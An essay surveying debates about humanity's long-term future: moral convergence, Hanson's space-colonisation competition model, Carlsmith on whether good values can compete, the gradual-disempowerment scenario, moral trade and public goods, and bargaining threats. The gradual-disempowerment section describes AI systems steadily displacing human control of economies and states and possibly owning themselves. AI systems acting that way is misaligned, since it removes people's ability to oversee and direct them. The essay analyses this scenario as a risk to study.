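Alternatively, there may be no such truths, and what is good may depend on what each person would want after reflecting in the way they think best. Morality would then be much closer to what people already want, but different people would have little reason to reach the same view. Even two utilitarians who agree that only pleasure matters would also have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that no one has yet had, and on which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare such agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

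### Where the argument is weakest

The difficulty of finding the best future matters only if nearly right futures are much worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) defend this premise separately in *No Easy Eutopia*. They argue that on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures captures most of the possible value. For example, if value rises in proportion to resources, a future comes close to the best only if almost all reachable resources go to some very specific use. But someone who thinks the future is about as good as it can get when her family is well and nothing terrible happens elsewhere doesn't need other people to converge on her values. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge such views but doubt that many of their readers hold them. Their readers are unusual, though, and a good part of humanity may hold similar views.

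People could also disagree about everything else and still regard each other's futures as good if enough of them, after reflecting, wanted other people to get what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that you and the people you now feel close to may change beyond recognition, so expecting to stay alike is like a six-year-old's certainty that she and a classmate will be best friends forever. This objection applies to people who care only about those who resemble them, but not to someone who wants others to get what they want however strange they become.

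They also compare reflection to a random walk. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. In their mathematical version, the expected distance grows with the square root of time. This comparison assumes its conclusion, because reflection would look like a random walk if good arguments did not pull people in any common direction. Two walkers who keep heading uphill on the same mountain will meet at the top however far apart they started. The random walk illustrates what happens without convergence, but it is not evidence that convergence won't happen.

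In the argument that assumes moral realism, the doubtful step is the inference that people would not act on the moral truth because it would seem alien to them. *Convergence and Compromise* allows in a footnote that, on strong forms of realism, reflection might itself create the desire to do good in people who lacked it. People might also find it hard to avoid the truth if every competent adviser had reached the same conclusion and many of their neighbours had accepted it.

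I would not count the argument as refuted by any of this, since each reply needs something favourable to be true. 

Moorhouse and MacAskill think people should mostly act as though broad convergence were possible. If it isn't, and you hold a billionth of the world's power, they calculate that multiplying your power a hundredfold might raise the value of the future by a millionth of what it would be worth if you controlled everything. If convergence is possible, the future is worth far more, and you could do as much good by raising humanity's chance of survival by one in 100,000. This is a reason to work on the hopeful case, not evidence that it is likely.

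### How much of the possible value they expect

The two essays give MacAskill's own estimate of the future's value. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after encountering some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise*, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after studying them more closely. In a summary of the essay, he attributes his optimism to the chance that some people will converge on the right view and trade with everyone else. He adds that he is setting aside the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, which he calls a big caveat.

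On Forethought's scale, 100% is a future so good that you would put the chance of a better one at only one in 10,000. Survival here means avoiding a future of almost no value this century. Since the estimate is an average, it could reflect a small chance of a superb future and a large chance of a poor one, or near certainty of a future in between.

A low percentage can also sound worse than it is. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse pointed out that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one could still be vastly better than today's world, and that all the joy and freedom in it would be real.

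MacAskill's figure is surprisingly close to Christiano's. Christiano's future is ten times worse than the ideal, so it is worth 10% of it, which is the top of MacAskill's range. The figures aren't fully comparable, because Christiano judged by his own values and assumed that bargaining would succeed, while MacAskill averaged over futures in which it might fail. Still, Christiano and his critics disagree much less about how good the future will be than about whether that is good news.

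## The view that competition will override what people want

Barnett and Christiano disagree about what people will choose, but both assume that people will be able to choose. Others think competition will not leave anyone that choice for long. If some groups grow faster than the rest, the fastest will eventually hold nearly everything, and they will have got there by putting all they own into further growth. Anyone who spends their wealth on enjoyment or on doing good will fall behind, so consumers and moralists would control only a shrinking share of resources.

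### Hanson's settlement model

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) works through this argument for the settlement of space, partly to explain why we see no aliens. In the model, space is almost empty except for "oases" such as stars. A probe lands at an oasis and builds a colony, which launches more probes. The settlers choose which oases to aim for, how long to grow before launching, how many probes to send, and how fast, far-ranging and sturdy to make them. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis they haven't reached, so the first to land gets it. He also assumes that settlers want different things and are free to act on what they want.

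The average speed of a line of settlers is

x / (s + d + x/v),

where x is the length of each hop, v the speed of flight, s the time a colony grows before launching, and d the time a probe needs to stop at the other end. Take hops of 50 light years at half the speed of light, and ignore d. Each flight lasts 100 years. Colonies that grow for 100 years before launching advance at a quarter of the speed of light on average, while colonies that grow for 25 years advance at 40% of it. But a colony that launches early has built fewer probes, and many probes die on the way, for instance by hitting dust.

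Hanson finds that at the front of space colonization, an average of only one probe from each colony survives to found another. Suppose a colony waits until it can launch a million probes and expects ten to survive. A rival could launch 100,000 a little sooner, expect one survivor, and move ahead. The rival's descendants then form the front, and others overtake them in the same way until each colony expects only one survivor. Settlers at the front will also devote a lot of resources to making their probes sturdy. If the danger per light year is constant, a million probes that are twice as good at getting through are worth a trillion ordinary ones.

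A colony at the front therefore has to devote all its resources to speed. If it spends some on comfort, art or charity, it has to launch later or launch too few probes to expect any to survive. This can happen even if none of the settlers wanted such a life, because those at the front are the descendants of settlers who lived that way.

The colonists at the front leave a great deal of matter and energy behind, which is surprising given the paper's title. They use only what they can exploit quickly, and collecting most of a star's light, for example, may take too long to be worthwhile. Few colonists remain behind the front, and those who do are in a hurry to catch up. Hanson compares the front to a wildfire that burns the kindling and mostly leaves the slow-burning trunks.

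People who wanted good lives and didn't mind being slow might do well out of those trunks. Hanson says slower waves of settlers with different preferences are perhaps the most serious omission from his analysis. A wave that set out from the same place at 79% of the first wave's speed would reach about half as much space (0.79 cubed is 0.49). The model also leaves out the resources needed to defend a colony, so we can't use it to judge whether the slower settlers would be safe.

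In a 1998 mailing-list exchange with Hanson, Wei Dai suggested the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between competing regions, leaving the interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to build a model to find out.

The result also requires many generations of settlers. Suppose two lineages start out equal, and one spends enough on good works to grow 1% less per generation. After two generations it still holds 49.5% of the total. After 100 it holds about 27%, and after 1,000 about 0.004%. Hanson's settlers hop between nearby stars, so they go through many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts this with settlement over very long distances, which involves few generations. A forum post, *Relativistic Colonization*, reports an argument by Stuart Armstrong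 and Anders Sandberg that a single solar system could send a probe directly to every galaxy within reach. Evolution would have little time to change settlers who spread this way, though a group that was faster from the start could still beat them.

### What evolution might do to values

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) what unrestrained competition would do to minds. In one of his scenarios, people who have uploaded themselves to computers replace more and more of their mental functions with standard modules that work better, until perhaps nobody conscious is left. In another, minds remain conscious but give up humour, music and play because these no longer help them compete. In both scenarios, civilisation would stay complex and productive but contain little that we care about. Bostrom thought that in some conditions the only remedy would be a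 *singleton*, a single top-level authority, such as a world government, that could change which kinds of being thrive.

In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that our descendants' behaviour in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson (2021) goes further and expects our distant descendants, whether biological or artificial, simply to value having more descendants. He notes that evolution has so far given humans a jumble of habits and desires that happened to produce descendants. In varied and changing environments, he argues, a creature that knows it wants descendants and works out how to get them should do better than one with such a jumble.

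Hanson thinks competition will override what people want under almost any government. If a democratic world state decided who may reproduce, evolution would favour people who were good at influencing the state, and under an autocrat it would favour people who were good at winning his favour. Evolution would also select against altruism that reduces reproduction. Someone who builds a useful bridge at the expense of her own lineage helps civilisation today but leaves fewer people inclined to build bridges. Hanson allows that in some environments the best way to reproduce might also serve other values, but he thinks this match would be hard to maintain.

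Christiano's far-sighted altruist can avoid part of this problem by putting off the bridge, gathering resources as hard as her rivals do, and building it later. This works if the competition ends, but Hanson describes a process that continues indefinitely. In that case, the time to build never comes, and each generation of altruists that loses patience leaves fewer heirs.

### What agreement can cure

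In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic on the character of its model Claude, asks whether good values would lose to other values even if equally capable AI systems worked for each. He separates this from the question of whether human workers can compete with machines. He thinks they can't in the long run, but that this need not matter, because AI systems could do all the work in the world and still direct it at what humans care about. Similarly, a guard you hire to protect your children serves your values even though you don't do the guarding yourself.

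Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two reasons why competition might override what people want. One is *negative-sum competition*, which leaves every party worse off than some available agreement would. In an arms race, each country would prefer that both keep small arsenals and spend the savings on something else. An agreement can be very hard to reach even though everyone involved wants one. Carlsmith hopes better technology will make promises easier to keep.

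The other reason is that the *strategy-stealing assumption* may be false. This is the assumption that agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use to gain power, and so have no built-in disadvantage. The term comes from the mathematics of games, and Christiano wrote about the assumption in 2019. His far-sighted altruist relies on it when she copies her rivals and puts off doing good.

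The assumption fails most clearly against *power-maximising values*, meaning the pursuit of growth and control of resources for their own sake. Carlsmith calls these values "locust-like", though he later regretted that the word makes beings who hold them sound like pests. His example is a group that burns a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster.

Suppose two groups leave the solar system for the same 1,000 galaxies, and each can travel 1% faster by burning 90% of every galaxy it takes. Both want the galaxies for some further purpose. If both burn, they stay level and take 500 each, but each has only the equivalent of 50 left to use. If they agree not to burn, they still take 500 each, and each has ten times as much to use.

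If one group has power-maximising values, it wants to burn galaxies anyway. If the second group refuses to burn them, it arrives second everywhere, reaching a galaxy a billion light years away about ten million years after its rival. If it burns them too, it keeps the equivalent of 50 galaxies. The second group would want an agreement to slow down, but its rival has no reason to sign one.

Carlsmith's conclusion that coordination can't solve this seems slightly too strong. The groups could agree to divide the galaxies instead of slowing down. If the power-maximisers took 600 and the others 400, each side would have more than it could get by racing. This would work only if the groups cared about how much they consume, not only how soon, and trusted each other across enormous distances. The power-maximisers would have the better bargaining position and might hold out for 900.

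### Other disadvantages of good values

Carlsmith lists several more ways in which strategy-stealing could fail. Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal. The most effective strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which would give an advantage to agents who don't mind them. Liberal democracies have done well for about a century, but he considers this weak evidence about which political systems would win in the long run. Good agents may also have fragile humans to protect. They may devote a lot of resources to making sure their successors share their values, while a rival who doesn't care what its successors want can use those resources elsewhere. Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others. And agents who don't stop to check whether they are making a mistake may move faster than those who do.

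A member of the audience objected that many of these could also hinder bad agents. A fanatic, for example, may have rules he won't break or a holy city to defend. Carlsmith agreed, and admitted that he was cheating a little by picking whichever rival has the advantage. Some possible set of values could almost certainly beat good ones, so the important question is whether such values are likely to arise and gain power. Carlsmith still worries about moral constraints in particular, because winning may require great ruthlessness whoever the opponent is.

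Another questioner suggested that competition rewards goodness, since firms compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve people in proportion to their money, so if power-maximisers have the money, a well-functioning market will sell them more ships.

### How much would be lost

The speed of light considerably weakens the galaxy-burning example. A probe already travelling at 99% of that speed can gain at most another 1%, however much fuel it burns. Accelerating a one-tonne probe to 99.9% of the speed of light takes only as much energy as the Sun gives off in about five millionths of a second. Even if waste, shielding and braking at the destination multiplied this by a billion, the Sun would supply it in under an hour and a half, and a large galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars. If everyone has enough energy to reach the top speed, the power-maximisers gain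 nothing by burning the rest of the galaxy.

Even a real 1% advantage matters much less between groups that start far apart. If two civilisations start a billion light years apart and one spreads 1% faster, the slower one still gets nearly half of the space between them. In the opposite direction, it can spread for 100 billion light years before the faster one overtakes it. Cosmic expansion puts most of that distance out of anyone's reach, so the slower civilisation loses little. But if two groups both start from Earth, the faster one reaches every distant galaxy first, so humanity should worry more about power-maximisers that arise on Earth than about distant ones.

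War could use up far more resources than travel does. Power-maximisers enjoy building weapons, as Carlsmith points out, so their neighbours can't talk them out of an arms race and may have to match them. How much this uses up depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented under the talk that he thinks defence is about 80% likely to have it, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can protect them without using up much. He concluded that letting power-maximisers compete freely might lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. A commenter replying under the LessWrong copy of the talk says targets in space are so distant that an attacker must use far more resources than the defender, but that the most efficient large structures may be unable to dodge, which would make them easy to hit.

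The 20% comes from treating the future as lost if attackers have the advantage and as nearly intact if defenders do. The second assumption is optimistic, because defence only protects what you reached first. If power-maximisers start from Earth and are faster, they will hold most of the galaxies, and easy defence will keep everyone else out. Greenblatt's figure makes sense if extra speed is hard to achieve, as the energy figures suggest, and if power-maximisers begin with a small share of the resources.

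His estimate also leaves out two other dangers of competition that he thinks could destroy about as much value. A race to launch the first probes could favour people who don't stop to reflect. And someone with few resources might trigger *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. He thinks there is roughly a 40% chance that triggering it is physically possible.

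Once there are no resources left to claim, the winners can pursue whatever purpose they were competing for, if they still have one. In Forethought's podcast interview *Consciousness and competition*, Carlsmith argues that even an objective moral truth might not preserve that purpose. If acting on the truth brings any competitive disadvantage, long competition will favour minds that feel less drawn to it, including minds that know what it is. Groups inside the winning civilisation may also keep competing after the last galaxy is taken.

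### The price of control

If agreement can't restrain power-maximisers, the obvious alternative is to stop anyone from creating them or to keep them weak. Carlsmith finds this frightening too, because it might require limits on reproduction, economic growth, new technology, weapons and the settlement of space. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

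People who call for such control usually picture their preferred version, which they may not get. Carlsmith mentions totalitarian rule, incompetence, stagnation, and the way guilds and monopolies crush newcomers. Control might also fail. Groups compete at every level of a society, and at each level those who come to value power for its own sake may gain a slight edge. A government would have to notice this over immense periods without also preventing people from learning and changing their minds. If it then met power-maximising aliens, it would probably lose. Carlsmith guesses that there are none within reach, since life may be extremely rare.

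Carlsmith tentatively concludes that the best futures require a good deal of restraint on competition, despite these risks. Hanson considers the same remedy in his 2021 post and rejects it. He expects a civilisation that stopped evolving to rot slowly while it clung to its old values, and he doesn't think keeping those values would justify that decline. The two agree about most of the mechanism, but Carlsmith has more hope of finding limited controls. When a questioner observed that liberal democracies already put targeted limits on capitalism, Carlsmith said his view was not very different.

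How much control is worth risking depends partly on how bad the alternative is. A civilisation of power-maximisers would need intelligence to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit its rivals. If any intelligent mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, such a civilisation would contain a great deal of consciousness. It might also be varied, with new ways of life always appearing. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty. He grants that competitors have reasons to cooperate, but they have little reason to be kind to the weak. He thinks we shouldn't simply let such a world happen, because it could plausibly be terrible.

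### Economies without human customers

Competition could override what people want much sooner, even if nobody wants power for its own sake. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well today largely because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to paying for labour. A farmer and a barista in different countries help provide your coffee because you can pay for it, and you can pay mainly because you work.

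If AI does the work, people no longer earn wages to spend. Firms that insist on human oversight lose to firms that let AI systems choose investments and suppliers. People stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which speeds up the change. States funded by taxes on AI companies have less reason to listen to citizens. The companies can use their wealth to influence law and public opinion, weakening the institutions that might have restrained them. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

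In the milder outcome, called relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control less and less of the economy. Suppose human consumption starts at 70% of output and rises tenfold while output rises a thousandfold. Consumption would then be 0.7% of output, and most of the rest might go into computing for purposes no human cares about. Barnett's prediction about the share of resources would be wrong, although nearly everyone would live better than before. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

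One objection is that the income workers lose goes to the owners of the machines, who are consumers too. Automation would then change which humans the economy serves, but it would still serve humans. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live on capital income or government payments. But property is only worth something while a state protects it, and they doubt that states will keep serving people they no longer need. They also think some AI systems may come to own themselves.

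Barnett and his co-authors point to Qatar, where citizens do very little of the work and live very well. It shows that a state can be generous to people whose labour it hardly uses. But Qatar's rulers are human, and its citizens are a small group whose support is cheap to keep. Barnett and his co-authors also expect social spending to keep growing as countries become richer, as it has in the past. But if it grew because workers could strike and governments needed their taxes, full automation would remove the cause.

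People might also see what was happening and stop it. A company owner could ask a loyal AI adviser to warn her if she was losing control of the company. Kulveit and colleagues reply that no single institution can hold out against pressure from the others. But much of this competition is negative-sum in Carlsmith's sense. Few voters, shareholders or ministers want an economy where none of their preferences matter, so most would gain from an agreement to prevent it. They would need to make that agreement while they still had enough power to enforce it.

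*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for leaving out parts of the mechanism. It observes that gradual scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That is a lot to assume about a period of such upheaval, because mass unemployment could bring riots, new governments or a collapse in the sales that pay for new data centres. Any of these could slow AI development while people still had the power to change its course.

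## The view that bargaining will give shared moral aims a large share

An agreement to keep AI from pushing people out of the economy would leave them in control of their resources, while other agreements could change how they use those resources. People who disagree about what is good, or who care mostly about themselves, might each give up something they value a little for something they value more. If enough people made such trades, moral aims could receive far more than people would have spent on them otherwise.

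### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) gave such deals their name and defined them as trades made possible by the parties' different moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he wouldn't much mind giving up meat, so he agrees to do it if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice in return for something they care about more.

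People on opposite sides of an issue can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. The two gifts would largely cancel out, so they both give to Oxfam instead. This can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca would then see the two political gifts as a net gain of $500 for her side, so she should prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for her campaign.

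Most of the roughly 4,300 Americans surveyed for Pelc's *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025) said they would accept such a deal. In a first survey, 86% agreed to redirect a $100 political donation to a charity if a supporter of the other party did the same, and 73% agreed to a similar swap between donors on opposite sides of the abortion debate. In a second survey, days before the 2024 election, 83% still accepted a party swap. But the donations were hypothetical, and people with strong views, who are most likely to have real donations to swap, were less willing than others.

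The most common specific worry was that the other person would cheat. In the first survey, 305 of the 1,122 people offered a party swap chose this as their main concern, while only 44 said the deal would betray their beliefs. The parties can partly solve this problem. For example, Victoria can ask Paul for a deposit, which he loses if she catches him eating meat. But she also has to believe that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, and Ord thinks contract law can't help with that. Some people might start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop.

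Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable and find good deals with almost no effort. In its largest example, most people want a very good version of ordinary life, while a minority of utilitarians want as much happiness as possible. The majority takes the Milky Way, and the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach. The majority gets nearly everything it wants from one galaxy, and the utilitarians give up only that one out of a vast number. Even if the utilitarians owned very little at first, they could trade claims close to home, which the majority prizes, for much larger claims far away.

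### When both sides want as much as possible

The division works because one galaxy is enough for the majority. If the majority also had linear preferences, it would lose almost everything by giving up the distant galaxies.

Suppose one woman owns a galaxy and wants as much pleasure to exist as possible, while her neighbour owns another and wants as much freedom as possible. They could fill both galaxies with societies that are both happy and free, a *hybrid good*. If a hybrid society is 60% as good as the ideal by each owner's standard, each gets 1.2 galaxies' worth of value instead of one. If it is only 40% as good, each would get only 0.8, so they wouldn't trade. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) explains that even a perfect hybrid would only double what each of them has. A hundredfold gain would require one good that was nearly ideal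 by a hundred different standards.

People with similar values may have even less to trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both value worship but believe in different gods. No act of worship can satisfy both of them, and either could more easily make a deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment.

Linear preferences may also become more common as people satisfy their other wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in 1,000 is an altruist when the bargaining happens, about one in 100 people with linear preferences will be an altruist. The other 99 would also want the distant galaxies, and hybrid goods would give them little reason to compromise.

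### Things that everybody wants a little

People with linear preferences can gain much more from a deal if they share a minor aim. A *moral public good* is something that many people want for moral reasons and that none of them can be excluded from once it exists. If extreme poverty ends, for example, everyone who wanted it to end gets their wish, whether or not they paid. Each of them is therefore tempted to *free-ride*, or let others pay.

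The idea is older than the debate about AI. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, a defence of free markets, Milton Friedman (1962) accepted that a believer in individual liberty might support state action against poverty while regretting that it had to be compulsory. In a passage that Forethought quotes, he says that the sight of poverty distresses him and that he benefits equally from its relief whoever pays for it. He adds that people might all be "willing to contribute to the relief of poverty, provided everyone else did".

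Hochman and Rodgers (1969), in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, turned this into an economic model. Mutt earns $10,000 a year, Jeff earns $3,000, and Mutt is happier when Jeff has more. Redistribution can therefore make both men better off, whereas economists had usually treated it as a loss to whoever pays, which only a judgement about fairness could justify. If Mutt were the only donor, he would probably give Jeff some money. But suppose there are two Mutts who each value an extra dollar for Jeff at 60 cents. Neither will give a dollar alone. If both give one, Jeff gets $2, which is worth $1.20 to each of them, so both would vote for a law that made them pay. With many donors, the temptation to free-ride is much greater, and Hochman and Rodgers suggest that this may be why governments exist.

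Waldmann (2007) observes in *The Simple Analytics of Progressive Income Redistribution* that redistribution can benefit everybody even if people have very little altruism, giving a stranger's well-being only 0.00001 times the weight of their own.

Christiano named the idea in *Moral public goods*, a blog post he wrote after the one on why the future might be good. He illustrated it with a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about herself as about all the peasants together. A coin does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about herself. Giving the coin away is therefore worth only a hundredth as much to her as keeping it. But if all thousand nobles give a coin, the gifts together are worth ten times as much to her as the coin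 she gave up.

A noble who doesn't care about the other nobles would most prefer a tax of about 45% on every noble's income, which would divide the kingdom's income equally between the two classes. Christiano likewise thinks the argument supports redistributing about half of income, not 99%.

One commenter objected that the nobles are just charitable enough to vote for redistribution but not quite charitable enough to give, and that real people may be different. Another argued that if donors really wanted a world without extreme poverty, they would have tried harder to organise joint action. On this view, donors mainly want to see themselves as good people, so collective bargains won't attract them much, because they get that satisfaction only from their own giving. Governments do take some joint action on poverty, including through the World Bank and an international target for foreign aid,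 but they seem to put more effort into cooperating on arms control and disease.

### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, who wrote the 2026 essay, apply this reasoning to the far future with two invented goods. *Self-sims* are simulations of oneself, and they stand for anything that one person values and nobody else does. *Consensium* is whatever best satisfies the values that everyone shares, perhaps civilisations full of happy people. People also buy ordinary comforts, which the essay calls *basics*. Each person's satisfaction is

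u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is the number of dollars she spends on her own basics, y the number she spends on her own self-sims, and g the number that everyone together spends on consensium. A dollar of self-sims is worth 5 billion times as much to her as a dollar of consensium. Ten billion people share $100 trillion equally, so she has $10,000.

In the first case, everyone decides separately. Once a person has spent x dollars on basics, another dollar of basics adds 1/(2√x) to her satisfaction. She therefore stops at $400 and spends the other $9,600 on self-sims, like the woman in the earlier example who wanted copies of herself. If ten billion people do the same, they spend $4 trillion on basics, $96 trillion on self-sims and nothing on consensium.

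Now suppose they make a binding agreement to spend their money in the same way. Each dollar she puts into consensium comes with a dollar from everybody else, which makes $10 billion in total. This adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to her satisfaction, twice as much as a dollar of self-sims, so she no longer buys them. She also cuts her spending on basics to $100, the point at which an extra dollar there adds only 0.05, and spends the other $9,900 on consensium. In total, people spend $1 trillion on basics and $99 trillion on consensium.

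| Who decides | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Everyone is better off by their own standards, and nobody had to become less selfish. The agreement raises each person's satisfaction from 260 (20 from basics and 240 from self-sims) to 505 (10 from basics and 495 from consensium).

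The group in this example is only just large enough, though. People value self-sims 5 billion times as much as consensium, so 4 billion people would buy no consensium even with perfect coordination. Nor would 10 billion people who cared about it a third as much. When people have linear preferences for both goods, the share that goes to consensium jumps from nothing to almost everything at a single threshold. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible. With the lower ratios, a group of thousands or millions would be large enough. But these ratios are guesses, because nobody has data on the preferences of people who don't exist yet.

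### Getting people to pay

If one person breaks the agreement while everyone else keeps it, she gets 260 from spending her own money and still enjoys almost all of the 495 from consensium. Her total is about 755, compared with 505 if she pays. Everyone else has the same incentive to break the agreement, and if they all do, each person is back at 260.

Social norms can discourage free riding in a small group, where people notice who hasn't contributed. Friedman thought public pressure could be enough in small communities but would work much less well in large, impersonal ones. Forethought agrees, and guesses that such pressure works best among hundreds or thousands of people. Norms are also hard to renegotiate, and they may require sacrifices for aims that few people share.

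Voluntary contracts look more promising, but they can still fail. Under an *assurance contract*, nobody pays unless enough people sign. Requiring everyone to sign prevents free-riding, but it lets one stubborn or confused person ruin the deal. If 90% is enough, each person can hope to be among the 10% who don't pay. Forethought models 1,000 people, each asked for $1, who value a dollar of consensium at one cent. If 900 sign, each signer pays $1 for something worth $9 to her, but the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. In a population of 100 million who value a dollar of consensium at a thousandth of a cent, success would be worth $900 to each person but has a probability of only 0.001%.

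These figures come from a model in which everyone decides once, at the same moment. Schemes in which people can see who has already paid might do better, and Forethought has studied them less. But free-riding may be hard to prevent. AI could enforce contracts, which would help Victoria and Paul, but a free-rider can refuse to sign one. People might also avoid paying by altering their own minds so that they no longer cared about consensium. The organisers would then leave them out of the deal and others would pay for what they used to want, but if everyone did this, nobody would be left to pay.

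A tax compels everyone to pay, so a voter may support one that funds something she would never pay for alone. Christiano therefore rejects David Friedman's claim in *The Machinery of Freedom* that donations can help the poor just as well as taxes.

But taxes also take money from people who don't want what it is spent on, and a minority's aims may get no funding. Friedman himself judged that most new government programmes of the preceding decades had failed, mainly because they forced people to act against their own interests. His objection is weaker when nearly all taxpayers want the tax, though each would still like to avoid paying it.

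Free-riding can also reappear between countries. Christiano imagines that people in rich countries care equally about themselves, their country and the world. Each country acting alone might then send 10% of its redistribution abroad, although everyone would prefer a treaty under which they all sent 50%. To solve this, Forethought prefers one government, or a fairly small number, that can tax for aims that citizens vote for.

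Forethought also proposes a much stranger solution, *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. Suppose reality is so vast that it contains enormous numbers of beings who reason much as you do but whom you can never contact. If you buy consensium, this is evidence that they will too, and you value theirs as much as your own. If you buy self-sims, they probably buy theirs, which are worthless to you. You no longer gain by free-riding, since it would be evidence that the others are free-riding too, and even a dictator would have a reason to fund the shared good. Forethought suggests that each dollar moved from self-sims could correspond to more than 10³⁰ dollars' worth of consensium. For this to work, such beings must exist, their choices must be correlated with yours, and you must share some aims with them and care about what happens in places you can't affect. You must also accept *evidential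 decision theory*, roughly the view that you should choose the action you would be happiest to learn you had chosen, even if it doesn't cause the good outcome. Someone who thinks only the effects of a choice matter will reject this, because your choice doesn't change what the distant beings do. Those who wrote the essay disagree about how large the multiplier is.

### What people would buy together

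All of these mechanisms make shared aims cheaper, which helps only if people respond to the price. Of the limits on the argument, this one has the most evidence behind it. People today rarely give away a much larger share of their income when they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had thought. This fits a fixed-share preference. Someone with this preference who spends 3% of her $10,000 on moral aims will spend $300 whether that buys $300 worth of consensium or, through an agreement with ten billion people, $3 trillion worth. Forethought shows that a person could come to have such a preference if her selfish and moral sides struck a bargain over her budget. She would then care about the amount she contributed, not the total.

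People who do respond to price may still prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. Forethought imagines a nationalist who gets 1 unit of satisfaction from a dollar of self-sims, 0.01 from a dollar that benefits her nation, and 0.0001 from a dollar of consensium. She has a billion fellow nationalists in a world of ten billion people. If each nationalist gives a dollar to the nation, she gains 10 million units. If everyone in the world gives a dollar to consensium, she gains only a million. Ten such nations would have no reason to make a further deal with each other, since funding consensium together would raise ten times as many dollars, each worth only a hundredth as much to her as a dollar spent on her nation.

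A shared aim may also be worthless or cruel. People might agree to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, or to leave huge regions of space empty as nature reserves. Forethought would rather people spent the money on themselves than on such aims, but expects these aims to be less common than good ones because most people's values aren't directly opposed. A group of only humans might also favour minds like their own over other minds that could get more happiness from the same resources. If bargaining works well, how strongly people care about their shared aims matters less, and what those aims are matters more.

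A government that can tax everyone to fund what the majority wants can also ban what only a minority wants. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares such bans to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Someone who thinks pleasure is all that matters could regard these laws as bans on the best things money can buy. A majority might hardly notice the loss if it banned some unfamiliar kind of happy mind, even if a minority thought the ban removed most of the future's value. Moral trade might persuade the majority to lift the ban, if the law let the minority offer something in return.

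### Threats

People who can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. She could commit herself to mistreating large numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, he has less to spend on what he values. If he refuses, she has to carry out the threat, because he wouldn't have believed one she could drop. Either way, he is likely to think the world would be better without her. People with good moral views may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose much of their wealth to extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat.

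Threats could do enormous damage even if they are rarely carried out. Suppose 99% of resources go to good things and 1% to carrying out threats, and each unit spent on harm does 100 times as much bad as a unit spent on good things does good. The total value is then 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons why harm might weigh so heavily. Some moral views count suffering for more than happiness, and some terrible things may take fewer resources to produce than anything that could make up for them. On other views, goodness has an upper limit, badness has none, and the two count separately. A large civilisation could then reach the limit, after which no amount of extra happiness would offset further cruelty.

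Joint funding of a shared good could make this worse, because a group that finds something all its members want may also reveal something they all hate. Forethought doesn't expect the group to end up worse off overall by its own standards, but accepts that this could be bad for people who care mainly about preventing suffering.

The obvious remedy is a law against threats, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that everyone would agree to one or that it would last. They admit they have not studied the subject much. Few people publish on it, partly because reading about threats may encourage some people to make them. This leaves a large gap in the case for bargaining, because nobody has a good estimate of how often people would carry out threats.

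### Spreading and concentrating power

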